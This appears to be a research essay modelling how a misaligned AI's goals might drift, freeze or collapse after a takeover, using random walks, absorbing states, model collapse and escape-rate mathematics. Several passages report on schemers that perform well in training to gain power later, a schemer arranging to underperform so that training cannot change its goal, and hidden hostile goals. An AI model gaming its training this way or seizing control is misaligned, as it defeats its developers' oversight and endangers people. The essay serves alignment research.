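Suppose an AI has a 1 percent chance of drifting during each task. Without resets, the chance that it has drifted after 100 tasks is 63 percent. If it is reset after every tenth task, the chance that it has drifted at any given time never exceeds 9.6 percent. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, make the same calculation for robots that learn by practice. A robot that pushes an object off the table may never be able to pick it up again, and regular resets by a person limit how much this risk builds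 up.

Frequent resets would make an AI bad at long projects, which require it to remember what it has learned. To address this, Forethought proposes a hierarchy in which fresh copies supervise experienced ones. The supervisors don't need to understand every decision, as long as they can stop a catastrophic one. They also don't need to hold all of a complicated goal. A central group of copies could interpret the goal, and the supervisors could check only whether every other copy intends to do what that group would want.

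It may be hard to tell drift from learning. If an experienced copy disagrees with a fresh one, it may have lost the original goal or it may have understood the world better. Forethought offers some tests, such as whether an accurate summary of the experienced copy's reasoning would convince a fresh copy that the experienced one had broken a rule they never wanted broken. An institution that feared drift enough could keep its AIs away from any argument that caused such disagreements. It could even stop philosophical inquiry or all technological progress. On Earth this might keep its values fixed for millions of years, but if it stopped technological progress too early, it might never be able to leave the planet.

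Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to avoid. It is less sure of this than of the institution's ability to preserve data, because it has no argument that rules out every possible source of drift. The institution would also need AIs that shared its goals in the first place. Forethought considers this an easier problem than the one developers face today, because human-level AIs would be enough and an institution with no rivals could use slow and wasteful methods.

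A misaligned AI with sole control of the world would have the same advantages. If several AIs were competing, none of them could safely stop technological progress, and the effort of checking every copy might put the most careful AIs at a disadvantage.

### Whether training could freeze a goal

A goal might also become absorbing earlier, during training. Carlsmith examines the "crystallization hypothesis" that once a schemer starts performing well in training in order to gain power later, its goals basically stop changing. The schemer is already aiming for as much reward as it can get, so a new goal could only make it aim for something that earns less. Training would then improve the AI's skills without changing its goals.

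Carlsmith doubts the crystallization hypothesis. He imagines that a trillionaire offers him billions of dollars to stack bricks in the desert for a million years. He has no interest in bricks, but he wants to give the money away at the end. While he works, a machine adjusts his brain, making whatever he just did more likely when he stacks better than expected and less likely when he stacks worse. If the hypothesis holds, he should accept the offer, because as long as he tries his best, the machine would improve his stacking without changing his goals. He thinks it more plausible that he would come to love well-stacked bricks and feel disgust at badly stacked ones, and he might no longer care about giving the money away.

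His explanation is that skills and values overlap. Noticing a crooked brick, being bothered by it and wanting to fix it all help a person stack bricks well, and they are also part of caring about bricks. Training that strengthens these tendencies to improve skill also changes the person's values.

In a milder example, an animal rights activist with the same kind of machine attached works on a factory farm for decades to earn money for animal charities. Carlsmith expects her to become less sensitive to the animals around her, but she might keep enough of her old values to donate the money. This fits a looser hypothesis that a schemer's goals keep changing, but much less than they otherwise would. In the model, steps away from such a goal are smaller or rarer but still happen, so the goal is not absorbing.

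Two further considerations count against complete crystallization. A schemer puts effort into thinking about its training and looking for chances to defect, so training might favour an AI that just does the task. And if many goals earn the same reward, a schemer's goal may drift among them. A schemer could try to prevent such changes by arranging to perform badly whenever its goal shifts, so that training would avoid shifting it. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard for any AI that isn't wildly superhuman, because the arrangement would have to react to very small changes, and training might remove it.

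Carlsmith's examples are thought experiments about people, so they show at most that complete crystallization isn't obvious. The overlap between skills and values would also matter after a takeover. An AI that trained its successors to be excellent miners might end up with successors that valued mining for its own sake. It would face the same problem its own developers had failed to solve, though it might do better.

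### Small errors in self-modification

Tětek and colleagues ask what happens to Everitt's result if the agent is slightly imperfect. Their agent can rewrite itself at every step and gets between 0 and 1 units of value per step. It discounts future value by a factor γ per step, so a unit of value t steps ahead counts as γ^t. Its expected total discounted value is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ).

They let the agent make choices whose expected value is up to ε below the best available. After t steps, the value it can still expect, judged by its original goal, may have fallen by as much as

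ε / γ^(t − 1)

until nothing is left to lose. The reason is that a loss of size δ at step t counts for only γ^(t − 1) × δ at the first step. The agent tolerates losses of up to ε at the first step, so it may accept a change that causes a far larger loss later.

If γ is 0.99, the agent can expect at most 100 units, so a tolerance ε of 0.1 is a thousandth of its maximum. The agent could lose about 0.27 units after 100 steps, about 10 after 460, and everything after about 690. With γ at 0.9 and the same tolerance relative to its maximum, an agent could lose everything within about 66 steps. Less patient agents are therefore more exposed, because the possible loss grows faster when γ is lower.

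Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that always choose what looks best to them but have a slightly wrong goal, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. These agents lose some value, but self-modification doesn't make the loss grow, because they never choose a change that looks worse to them. An agent with perfect judgement would therefore keep even a slightly wrong goal indefinitely, while a slightly careless agent might lose the right one.

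The bound describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. They also leave out the tools Forethought describes, such as going back to an earlier version.

The result weakens the argument, based on Omohundro's reasoning, that every goal of a misaligned AI is absorbing. But it gives no reason for optimism about where the goals would go next, because an agent can lose everything it once valued without coming to care about people.

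### Nearly absorbing goals

Even a well-protected goal may leave some chance of change. If the AI leaves its goal with probability ε₁ at the first step, ε₂ at the second and so on, the chance that it still has the goal after n steps is

(1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂) × ... × (1 − εₙ)

Shaik and Venkataraman use this product for the opposite event, in which a robot avoids getting stuck. They point out that the product shrinks to zero if the risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. Likewise, an AI that has a constant 1 percent chance of leaving its goal at each step is certain to leave it eventually. It stays for 100 steps on average, and half of such AIs have left after 69.

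If an AI's chance of losing its goal starts at 1 percent and halves at every step, about 98 percent of such AIs keep the goal forever. As long as the chance at each step is below 1, an AI is certain to lose its goal eventually if the chances add up to infinity, but not if they add up to a finite number.

An AI can be certain to leave its goal eventually but take far too long for that to matter. Suppose its chance of leaving is 1 percent at the first step, 1/2 percent at the second, 1/3 percent at the third, and so on. These chances add up to infinity, so the AI will leave its goal at some point. But 87 percent of such AIs would still have the goal after a million steps, and half would still have it after about 10^30 steps.

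If both ends of the eleven-state example are nearly absorbing, with a constant 1 percent chance of leaving at each step, the AI still reaches goal 0 first in 70 percent of runs. In the long run, though, it spends 46 percent of its time at each end, wherever it started. Moving from goal 0 to goal 10 takes about 1,090 steps on average, because nine out of ten exits from goal 0 lead back to it before the AI reaches goal 10. If the AI revises its goals daily, the move takes about three years. If its goals change only when it builds a successor every thirty years, the move takes more than 30,000 years, and humans may no longer exist by then.

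### Human-compatible goals can protect themselves too

Everything that would keep an AI at goal 0 could also keep it at goal 10. An AI that cared about people would expect worse outcomes for them if it stopped caring, so by Omohundro's argument it would protect that concern, and it could use the same copies, votes and resets to do so. Forethought sees this as a reason to want some stability, since humane values or democracy might not last without it. The institution Forethought describes would resist every change except those from a few sources the institution endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

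The protection would have to be very good. With daily revisions and a constant 1 percent chance of exit at each step, the AI would stay at goal 10 for just over three months on average. For the AI to have a 99 percent chance of staying there for 300 years, the exit chance would have to be below about 1 in 11 million per step.

A slight concern for people, which Greenblatt thinks might be enough to keep them alive, could be especially hard to protect. If people account for a billionth of what an AI values, an AI that stops caring about them loses only about a billionth by its own standards. An AI that tolerates errors of a tenth of a percent might make such a change without hesitating. Digital copying would preserve the slight concern as exactly as everything else, so the danger would come mainly from what the AI learned and from the changes it chose to make.

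## Collapse into simple goals

An AI's goals can get stuck even if it does nothing to protect them. Suppose it has many values and passes them on to its successors imperfectly. Some values drop out, and if nothing restores them, later versions have fewer and fewer, perhaps only one. They can't recover the lost values because no copy is left to learn from.

### Values copied at random

Population geneticists have a simple model of this kind of loss. A population contains N copies of a gene, in different versions. Each copy in the next generation duplicates a randomly picked copy from the present one, so some copies get picked several times and others never. For an AI, the copies could be N examples of behaviour that a successor learns from, each reflecting one value.

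Let variety be the chance that two copies picked from the same generation carry different values. Two copies in the new generation have the same parent with probability 1/N, and then they must agree. Otherwise they have different parents, and they differ as often as any two copies in the old generation did. On average, then,

new variety = (1 − 1/N) × old variety

When N is 20, variety falls by 5 percent per generation, so half of it is gone after 13.5 generations. When N is 1,000, losing half takes 693 generations.

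The process stops when every copy carries the same value. Since each copy is equally likely to be picked, a value's average share never changes. A value that starts with a 5 percent share must end up in every copy or in none, so it becomes the only value 5 percent of the time and vanishes the other 95 percent. Most losses come early. A value carried by one copy in twenty has a 36 percent chance of vanishing in the first generation (0.95^20) and a more than 80 percent chance of vanishing within ten. If an AI began with twenty different values and ten generations of successors were built this way over 300 years, the last would have three or four of those values on average.

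The eleven-state example can describe the same process if each goal's number is how many of ten copies carry a human-compatible value. An AI that starts at 3 ends at 10 in 30 percent of runs and at 0 in 70 percent. These odds match the gambler's ruin because the average stays at 3 in both cases. The AI reaches 0 or 10 sooner, in about 11 generations on average instead of 21 steps, because a single generation can move it several places.

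In this version, the outcome depends heavily on how many compatible values people need to survive. If one in ten were enough, the AI would start inside the human-compatible region, and the collapse would take it out of that region in 70 percent of runs.

The model assumes that all values copy equally well. If a value carried by one of twenty copies were 5 percent less likely to be copied than its rivals, its chance of taking over would fall from 5 percent to about 1.6 percent. With a 5 percent advantage, its chance would rise to about 11 percent. The model also assumes that no new values enter, so it is equivalent to the coin-flipping chain of learners without a prior. Finally, it assumes that copying works by drawing samples, whereas an AI that duplicated its parameters exactly would lose no values.

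### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar loss, called model collapse, in AI models that learn from the output of earlier models. Rare material disappears first, and later the output may barely resemble the original data.

Part of their argument applies the resampling model to pieces of data instead of genes. Each model learns perfectly how often each kind of item occurs in M samples from its predecessor. A kind that makes up less than 1/M of the predecessor's output is expected to appear less than once in those samples, so it is likely to go missing. Once all the samples are of one kind, every later generation produces only that kind. The chain is certain to reach one of these absorbing states eventually, and the probability that a given kind is the one left equals its original frequency.

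If the data are numbers that follow a bell curve, each generation estimates the mean and variance from n samples of the previous curve, then draws n samples from the new one. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance shrinks to zero, while the expected squared distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, pointed out that this distance grows because the mean follows a random walk. But the walk's steps shrink with the variance, so the growth in expected squared distance comes from a few extreme runs. With 20 samples per generation, the variance typically halves about every 13 generations, and the mean typically settles about one original standard deviation from where it began. A collapse that worked like this would therefore usually leave an AI with a goal from the range it already had.

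Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a continuation of every passage, then trained the next model on those continuations, and so on. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The first model scored 34, and later generations trained only on generated text scored 20 to 28 points higher. One chain started from a passage about medieval church towers, and by the ninth generation the output was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

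When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original text in every generation, performance fell only slightly. They also trained those models for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of keeping the original text.

The experiment differs from the theory in several ways. The models generated text by searching for highly likely continuations, which favored common phrases. Later generations also produced some text that the first model would almost never have written, so the process was adding errors as well as losing rare material. No chain reached an absorbing state in the few generations the researchers ran.

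### Keeping the original data

Many later studies ask what happens if each generation adds to the old data instead of replacing them. A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a dataset of fixed size, and the first estimate has an average squared error of v. If each generation uses only its predecessor's output, every new dataset adds another v, which makes 10v after ten generations. If each generation pools all the data so far, the k-th dataset is only 1/k of the pool. Its error shifts the estimate by only 1/k as much and adds only v/k². The total is

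v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...)

which never exceeds π²/6 × v, or about 1.64v. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from this limit. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise concludes that accumulating data avoids collapse and does not merely delay it.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes nearly the opposite, that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Part of the conflict is over what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, two teams looked at the same graph of an image generator's error, which doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen at all, and the other disagreed because the error had stopped rising.

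Schaeffer and colleagues think the most alarming predictions depend on throwing away all the old data, which developers don't do. But they consider the loss of rare material a real threat. That loss may matter most for human survival, because a slight concern for people would be rare material in an AI with many other interests.

More recent work has mostly added conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse if the models are sufficiently well behaved, but that some models still collapse severely. In a simulation in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the output kept spreading out when 10 percent of each round's data were fresh and stayed stable when 90 percent were. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds that more human data is needed than earlier work implied. Few researchers now dispute that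 a model trained only on its predecessor's output will degrade, or that enough original data can prevent this, but researchers still disagree about how much is enough.

For a misaligned AI, "original data" could mean either a record of its own early values or human writing. Training every successor on that record would avoid collapse but would also preserve the misalignment. If the AI kept returning to human writing instead, it could recover values it had lost or acquire ones it never had.

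### Many values merged into one

A mind can also simplify its values by thinking about them. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes how an agent may come to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake might then lie whenever it seemed useful.

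Ngo expects early general AIs to have a mixture of values that training rewarded, such as obedience, curiosity and gathering resources. An AI might merge curiosity and gathering resources into a desire for power over the world. It might do this only when it meets a new situation, just as a politician might not think seriously about what to do with power until after winning the election.

A preference for simple goals competes with what Ngo calls conservatism, the preference for keeping the values one has. He is therefore sceptical of the classic story in which an AI ends up wanting to fill the universe with tiny molecular shapes, because its earlier versions would have found that goal alien and resisted it. A goal is also simple only relative to the concepts an AI already uses. "Maximise power" would be simple for almost any capable AI, and "maximise human flourishing" might not be much more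 complicated.

A commenter asked why an agent would make such a change. If it values X, Y and Z, and discovers a principle W that generates all three, it can use W as a shortcut and still check the results against X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that X, Y and Z often conflict or don't settle new cases, so an agent that wants its thinking to make sense has a reason to adopt W. Another commenter pointed out that conflicts can also make values more complicated, because an agent can add an exception for each hard case, much as chess experts do when they refine their rules.

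The first commenter suggested instead that people simplify their values because they reason with a shortcut for so long that they forget it was one. An AI with a better memory might never make that mistake. Ngo's mechanism therefore requires either forgetfulness or a desire for order strong enough to override particular values, and nobody has shown that advanced AIs would have either. Ngo agrees that the idea is very speculative.

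He also describes how an AI might lose a hostile goal. If a schemer's hidden goal rarely affects its behaviour, training might remove that goal and make the AI care about good behaviour directly, because that is simpler. This could help before a takeover, but an AI in power would no longer need to hide its goal and would act on it all the time.

### Successors that inherit only the strongest values

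*Value drift threat models* describes a hypothetical AI with a thousand desires, one of which happens to be exactly the concern for humans that its developers wanted. The AI builds a successor, which builds another, and after many generations the only desires left are those that every generation passed on. The desires to seek power and build tools would survive because they are useful in almost any environment. Concern for humans probably would not, because each successor would understand it a little differently and nothing outside a very powerful AI would correct these changes.

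According to the essay, a few desires may also have far more influence than the rest. Suppose each desire's influence is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so that the tenth has a tenth of the influence of the first. With a thousand desires, the first has 13 percent of the total influence and the five-hundredth has less than 0.03 percent. If the successor inherits only desires with at least 1 percent, 13 survive and 987 disappear in a single generation. Under random resampling, a weak desire would still have a chance in proportion to its share.

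However, the same rule then stops removing anything, because the 13 survivors divide all the influence among themselves and even the weakest now has 2.4 percent. For the collapse to continue, something would have to weaken the lesser desires in every generation. The essay suggests this could happen if an AI designing a successor wrote down only what it could easily defend. People similarly tend to leave out things like fun when they write moral philosophy, because they have to justify everything they value.

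An AI that noticed the loss might stop it, welcome it as moral progress, or find that it could no longer resist it. The essay has no data on which is likely. The argument is also weaker for an AI that can copy itself exactly, because such an AI must choose what to include only when it designs a new kind of mind.

### Noise that simplifies networks

Training itself can remove parts of a network. Developers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each small random batch of examples. Because the batches differ, every adjustment is noisy. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) found in *Stochastic Collapse* that this noise can draw a network towards simpler versions of itself.

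An invariant set is a set of parameter settings that training cannot leave once it has entered. For example, if all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, the neuron contributes nothing, and in many networks training then never changes those weights. Similarly, if two neurons in the same layer have identical weights, training adjusts them identically, so they stay identical.

Near such a set, the noise shrinks along with the distance to it, and this creates a pull. Suppose a weight grows by half or shrinks by half at each step, with equal chances. Its average stays the same, but one growth and one shrinkage together leave only 1.5 × 0.5 = 75 percent of it. After ten of each, less than 6 percent is left. The continuous version is

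dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dB

where θ is the weight, μ is the rate at which training would make it grow, ζ is the strength of the noise and dB is the same kind of random number as dW in the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. The weight dwindles to zero if μ is less than ζ²/2. With enough noise, a weight can therefore disappear even though the network would perform better with it.

Chen and colleagues looked for this effect in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and found large groups of neurons with nearly identical weights. Higher learning rates, which make each adjustment larger and noisier, generally left fewer independent neurons. The simplification was useful, since networks that trained longer at a high rate classified new images better once the researchers lowered it. Their analysis of a simpler network suggests that lowering the rate can also make some attractive invariant sets repelling.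 The network then moves away from those sets, but takes longer to leave if it had come closer to them.

Duplicate neurons in an image classifier are relevant to the loss of values only if a value depends on particular parts of a network and training rarely gives those parts a strong signal. Both a slight concern for people and a hidden wish to harm them might meet these conditions.

### Whether closed societies of agents must lose safety

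In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that a society of AI agents cannot keep improving itself, stay cut off from humans and remain safe, all at the same time. By "safe" they mean that the agents' output matches an ideal distribution of text under human standards.

The proof uses the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. If each generation learns only from the one before, the information that the agents carry about human standards cannot increase, as a photocopy of a photocopy can't restore detail that the first copy lost. But the inequality allows the information to stay the same. This information is also a measure of how much the agents' state reveals about the standards, not of whether the agents follow them.

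Wang and colleagues need two more conditions to prove a decline, rather than just that an increase is impossible. Some kinds of safe output must already be so rare that they often fail to appear in the training samples, and training must tend to make missing kinds rarer still. The output then moves away from the ideal, but this includes cases where the agents still write only safe text with less variety. The theorem therefore describes a way that safety could decline, but doesn't prove that every closed society becomes dangerous.

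They also ran two self-improving systems for 20 rounds, using agents based on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. In one, the agents kept retraining on questions they had generated themselves. The average harmfulness of their answers to an attack of 50 harmful requests rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the other, the agents learned by storing summaries of their conversations. Their vulnerability to attack grew more slowly, but their truthfulness fell faster. The agents were already quite unsafe under attack at the start, and because both systems were closed, the test can't show that isolation caused the decline.

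The inequality implies that if a misaligned AI in power had no access to people or their writing, its later versions could not learn more about human values than the first one knew. They could become compatible with those values only by chance or by using information they already had. This limit would not apply to an AI that could still observe living humans, though it might not care about what it saw.

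### Whether a simple goal is hostile or permanent

None of these mechanisms favours hostility to humans as such. Ngo considers some mergers helpful, such as when an AI combines obedience and human morality into the single goal of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. In the resampling model, hostile values are as likely to vanish as kind values with the same share.

Collapse can still be bad for people on average. If Greenblatt is right that even a very slight concern for people might keep them alive, an AI with many values is more likely to have one that protects them. Suppose an AI has twenty equally common values, one of which is a concern for people. If it collapses to a single value, it has only a 5 percent chance of keeping that concern. Losing a hostile value doesn't make up for this, because an AI that is indifferent to people could still kill them.

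The simple goal may not last, either. An AI that lost its other values by accident has not necessarily protected the one that remains. It will keep that single goal only as long as it acquires no new values.

In the ten-copy version of the eleven-state example, suppose that each copy has a 1 percent chance of coming from an outside source, and that half of the values in that source are human-compatible. An AI at goal 0 then has about a 5 percent chance per generation of picking up at least one compatible value, so it stays at 0 for about 20 generations on average. A single compatible value usually disappears, and reaching goal 10 takes roughly 200 generations. An AI with one generation a day would need less than seven months. An AI that built a successor every thirty years would need about 6,000 years, and by then it could learn about people only if they or their records had survived.

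## The three models compared, and combinations of them

Whether people survive a misaligned AI depends on different things in each model. In a random walk, survival depends mostly on the size of the human-compatible region and the number of ways goals can vary. With mean reversion it depends on the attractor's position, and with absorbing states it depends on where the goals start and which goals the AI would protect from change. The numbers in the table come from the eleven-state example, with both end states absorbing in the last column.

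| | Unbiased random walk | Mean reversion | Absorbing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | No direction is likelier than another, and nothing stops the changes | Something keeps pulling goals to the same place, even after a takeover | The AI never loses certain goals once it has them |
| Starting point | Stops mattering in a bounded space, but can matter forever in an unbounded one | Stops mattering after a few half-lives | Matters forever |
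| Size of the region | Sets the long-run share of time and, in many dimensions, the chance of arriving at all | Matters most when it decides whether the attractor is inside | Matters most when it decides which absorbing goals are inside |
| More time | Makes arrival likelier, but not staying | Brings goals to the attractor, then adds only excursions from it | Helps until the AI gets stuck, then does nothing |
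| Do goals ever enter the region? | Certain on the row, unlikely in many dimensions | Certain on the row, after 17 steps on average (attractor at 10) or 1,900 (attractor at 3) | In 30% of runs |
| Share of time there | 9.1% | 44% (attractor at 10) or 0.13% (attractor at 3) | Eventually all of it in 30% of runs, none in the rest |
| Where do goals end? | Nowhere | Nowhere, though they stay mostly near the attractor | At goal 10 in 30% of runs, at goal 0 in 70% |

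Given unlimited time, arrival on the row is certain in the random-walk and mean-reverting models but not in the absorbing-state model, so the absorbing-state model looks worst for people.

### Arriving before it is too late

A simple way to add a deadline to the example is to give each step a 1 percent chance of being the one that comes too late for humans. People then have 100 steps on average, which is 300 years if the AI's goals change every three years and a little over three months if they change daily.

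Physicists have studied the same problem for particles that can decay before they reach a target. Balakrishnan, Abad and colleagues (2019), in *First-passage properties of mortal random walks*, consider a walker that survives each step with probability q. The risk of death doesn't affect where the walker goes, so a walk that would reach the target after t steps gets there alive with probability q^t. For the AI, this gives

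chance of arriving in time = average of 0.99^t over all runs

With the attractor at goal 3, the chance is 4.6 percent, and nearly all of it comes from a few runs that arrive early. Discounting the average wait of about 1,900 steps would instead give 0.99^1900, or about 5 in a billion, which is far too low.

The chance can be worked out one place at a time. Let H(i) be the chance that an AI at goal i gets to goal i + 1 before it is too late. The AI either moves up at once or drops to i − 1 and has to climb both places, so

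H(i) = 0.99 × up / (1 − 0.99 × down × H(i − 1))

where "up" and "down" are the chances of each move. At goal 0 a downward move leaves the AI where it is, which amounts to setting H(−1) to 1. Multiplying H(3) to H(9) together gives the chance of getting from goal 3 to goal 10 in time. In the unbiased walk these seven factors fall from 93 percent to 88 percent, and their product is 48 percent. If goal 0 absorbs, H(0) is zero and the product falls to 23 percent.

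Balakrishnan and colleagues also give an exact formula for a row like this one, and it yields 49.9 percent. The figures differ because their walker always moves to 1 when it is at 0, whereas half of the AI's moves at goal 0 leave it there.

| Chance of reaching goal 10 in time | 0.1% risk per step | 1% risk per step | 10% risk per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased walk | 91% | 48% | 3.9% |
| Attractor at goal 3 | 34% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
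| Attractor at goal 10 | 98% | 84% | 22% |
| Unbiased walk, goal 0 absorbs | 29% | 23% | 3.6% |

With the 1 percent deadline, moving the attractor from goal 10 to goal 3 changes the result more than any other difference between these models. But how the models rank depends on the deadline. An attractor at goal 3 is slightly better for people than an absorbing goal 0 when there is plenty of time, because the AI has more chances to reach goal 10, but it is much worse at 1 percent. With a risk of 10 percent per step, it hardly matters whether goal 0 absorbs, since an AI that drifts to 0 would rarely have time to get back to 10.

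A deadline also makes distance matter much more. Without one, an unbiased walk on a row with no lower end is certain to reach its target eventually. If the deadline has a 1 percent chance of falling at each step, each additional place of distance multiplies the chance of arriving in time by about 0.87. The chance is then 37 percent for a target seven places away and about 0.005 percent for one seventy places away.

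The runs that arrive in time are unusually fast. In the unbiased walk on the eleven-state row, they take 56 steps on average, compared with 98 for all runs. People who survived such an AI might therefore see a fairly quick improvement in its goals and wrongly conclude that something had been pulling the goals in the right direction.

The constant risk is a convenient assumption, and it affects the result somewhat. If humans were certain to last exactly 100 steps, the unbiased walk would reach goal 10 in time in 64 percent of runs instead of 48 percent. The constant risk is worse for people because they often last only a few dozen steps under it.

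These figures are all chances that the AI reaches the region, but people also need it to stay there. Suppose the 1 percent risk applies again whenever the AI's goals are outside the region. With the attractor at goal 10, people who had survived until the AI first arrived would survive about 40 of its excursions on average, or about 180 steps, and their chance of surviving forever would be zero. The 48 percent figure is a chance of lasting survival only if goal 10 is absorbing and goal 0 is not, and the 23 percent figure only if both are.

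### Goals that freeze wherever they are

In the freezing version of the unbiased walk, the AI eventually freezes whichever goal it has. With a 1 percent chance of freezing per step, it ends at goal 10 in 7.0 percent of runs.

The deadline calculation explains most of this number. A 1 percent chance of freezing cuts a walk short just as a 1 percent chance of extinction does, so in 48 percent of runs the AI reaches goal 10 before it freezes. Because it keeps moving away again, it freezes at goal 10 in only 14.5 percent of those runs, or 7.0 percent of all runs.

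| Version of the example | Freezes at a compatible goal |
|---|---|
| 1% chance of freezing per step, no pull, only goal 10 compatible | 7.0% |
| Chance of freezing falls to 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Chance of freezing rises to 10% | 1.5% |
| Attractor at goal 10 | 38% |
| Goals 6 to 10 all compatible | 38% |
| Attractor at goal 3 | 0.1% |

Slower freezing can raise the chance of freezing at goal 10 to at most 9.1 percent, the share of its time that an unbiased walk spends there without freezing. A pull towards goal 3 makes the largest difference, cutting the chance by a factor of about 60. An AI that is going to freeze therefore needs either a favourable pull or a large region to freeze in, and extra time can't replace them.

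Roger Dearnaley worries about a similar sequence of drift followed by lock-in, but for human values. In *What's your p(weird)?* he assumes that developers succeed in aligning superintelligent AI, which then wants whatever people want. That AI would also make people's wants very easy to change, through persuasion, drugs, genetic engineering and brain implants. He compares this to bolting a weathervane to the front of a self-driving car and programming the car to go wherever the weathervane points. Each change might look good to most people at the time, but many changes might add up to a result that today's humans would reject completely.

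Dearnaley isn't certain how such a feedback loop would behave, but he suspects values would take a chaotic random walk through a space of roughly a billion dimensions, moving further and further away until they reach a strong attractor and lock in. He thinks lock-in of "some random values attractor" is likely sooner or later, and puts his overall probability of this kind of future at about 50 percent.

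The mathematics of random walks supports only part of that claim. In a billion dimensions, a walk has practically no chance of hitting any particular small target, so lock-in would be inevitable only if attractors were extremely common or very large. Inevitable lock-in is easier to defend in the freezing model, where values can lock in anywhere without first reaching an attractor.

Early freezing would also have opposite effects in the two cases. With a 1 percent chance of freezing per step, values typically end up about ten step lengths from where they began, and with a 10 percent chance, only about three. If they began as present human values, Dearnaley would want them to stay close, though he thinks freezing today's values outright would be a mistake. If they began as the goals of a misaligned AI, staying close is bad for people.

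Several readers doubted that the walk would happen. One distinguished final values from instrumental ones, which people hold because they think they serve something else. This reader argued that learning new facts should change only instrumental values, so an aligned AI would recognise random change in final values as a loss and prevent it. Dearnaley answered that human values don't divide so neatly, because evolution built in many useful preferences as if they were ends in themselves. Another reader asked what would keep values changing once people had resolved the inconsistencies in them. If nothing did, the remaining quirks would become permanent. In the model, this would be a walk whose steps shrink until it stops, and it might not get far.

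### Several attractors with rare jumps between them

Goal space might contain more than one attractor. An AI could then stay near one for a long time before a rare run of changes carried it into the reach of another.

Suppose that in the eleven-state example goal 3 attracts from every goal up to 6, and goal 10 attracts from goal 7 upwards. The chance of moving with the pull is 70 percent, as before. An AI at goal 3 has to move up three places against the pull before goal 10 attracts it. It reaches goal 10 after about 200 steps on average, compared with 1,900 if goal 3 were the only attractor. If each step has a 1 percent chance of bringing the deadline, the AI reaches goal 10 in time in 31 percent of runs, compared with 4.6 percent with goal 3 as the only attractor.

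The wait grows steeply with the distance the AI has to climb. Against a 70 to 30 pull, each additional place requires one more unlikely move, and most failed attempts take the AI back towards the bottom. Each additional place therefore multiplies the wait by a factor that approaches 7/3, so ten additional places multiply it by about 4,800.

For continuous change, physicists picture the pull as a landscape in which goals roll downhill. Attractors are the bottoms of valleys, and a barrier is the height of the pass between two of them. When noise is weak, the average wait before the goals cross the pass is approximately

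C × e^(B/D)

Here B is the height of the barrier, D is σ²/2, where σ is the strength of the noise, and C depends on how sharply the landscape curves at the bottom of the valley and at the top of the pass. Physicists call the corresponding escape rate the Kramers rate. *Diagonal Frog meets ADI* (2026) checked the formula numerically for a landscape with two equal valleys. The formula was within 10 percent of the computed value throughout, and was more accurate for high barriers.

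*Weak-Form Recovery of Stochastic Generators* (2026) has an example with a barrier of 1/4 and σ equal to 0.5. D is then 0.125, C is about 4.4, and the average wait is 4.4 × e², or about 33 units of time. Halving σ divides D by four and raises the wait to about 13,000. The landscape and its attractors are the same in both cases, but an observer watching for a thousand units of time would see frequent jumps in the first and probably none in the second.

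A strong attractor can look like an absorbing state. In the eleven-state version with two attractors, raising the pull from 70 to 90 percent lengthens the average wait from 200 steps to about 4,100 and cuts the chance of arriving in time from 31 to 2.2 percent. At 90 percent pull, an observer who followed the AI for 300 steps would have a better than 90 percent chance of not seeing it reach goal 10. The stronger pull would also hold the AI near goal 10 for longer if it got there. No other change tried here affects the result as much. For instance, moving the boundary between the two attractors down by two places shortens the wait from 200 steps to 38.

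When a valley has several exits, the lowest pass matters most. *Data-driven analysis of metastability in a stochastic bistable system* (2026) describes how, under weak noise, escapes happen almost entirely along one most probable path. Suppose B/D is 8 for the pass towards goals that are worse for people and 10 for the pass towards human-compatible ones, and the passes are otherwise alike. About 88 percent of escapes then lead to the worse goals, and if D halves, 98 percent do. It hardly matters whether the compatible goals are closer or cover a larger region if the pass to them is higher.

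The same effect partly justifies using a single row of goals. *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (2026), which applies the Kramers rate to AI systems that keep learning new tasks, argues that escapes concentrate in the few directions with low barriers. One coordinate can then describe the escape even if the system has many coordinates.

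Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, tested the exponential law on language models stuck in loops, repeating the same phrase. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a model scores every possible next token. Farid treated the score gap between the repeated token and its highest-scoring alternative as the barrier, and the sampling temperature as the noise. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models, escapes from the loops followed the law.

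With only one rival and a gap of 5, the formula gives an average wait of about 150 tokens at a temperature of 1 and about 22,000 at a temperature of 0.5. The gap also grew while a model was in a loop, but it eventually levelled off, which leaves a constant chance of escape. If the gap had kept growing fast enough, it could have trapped the model forever. Larger models needed a higher temperature to escape the same kind of loop.

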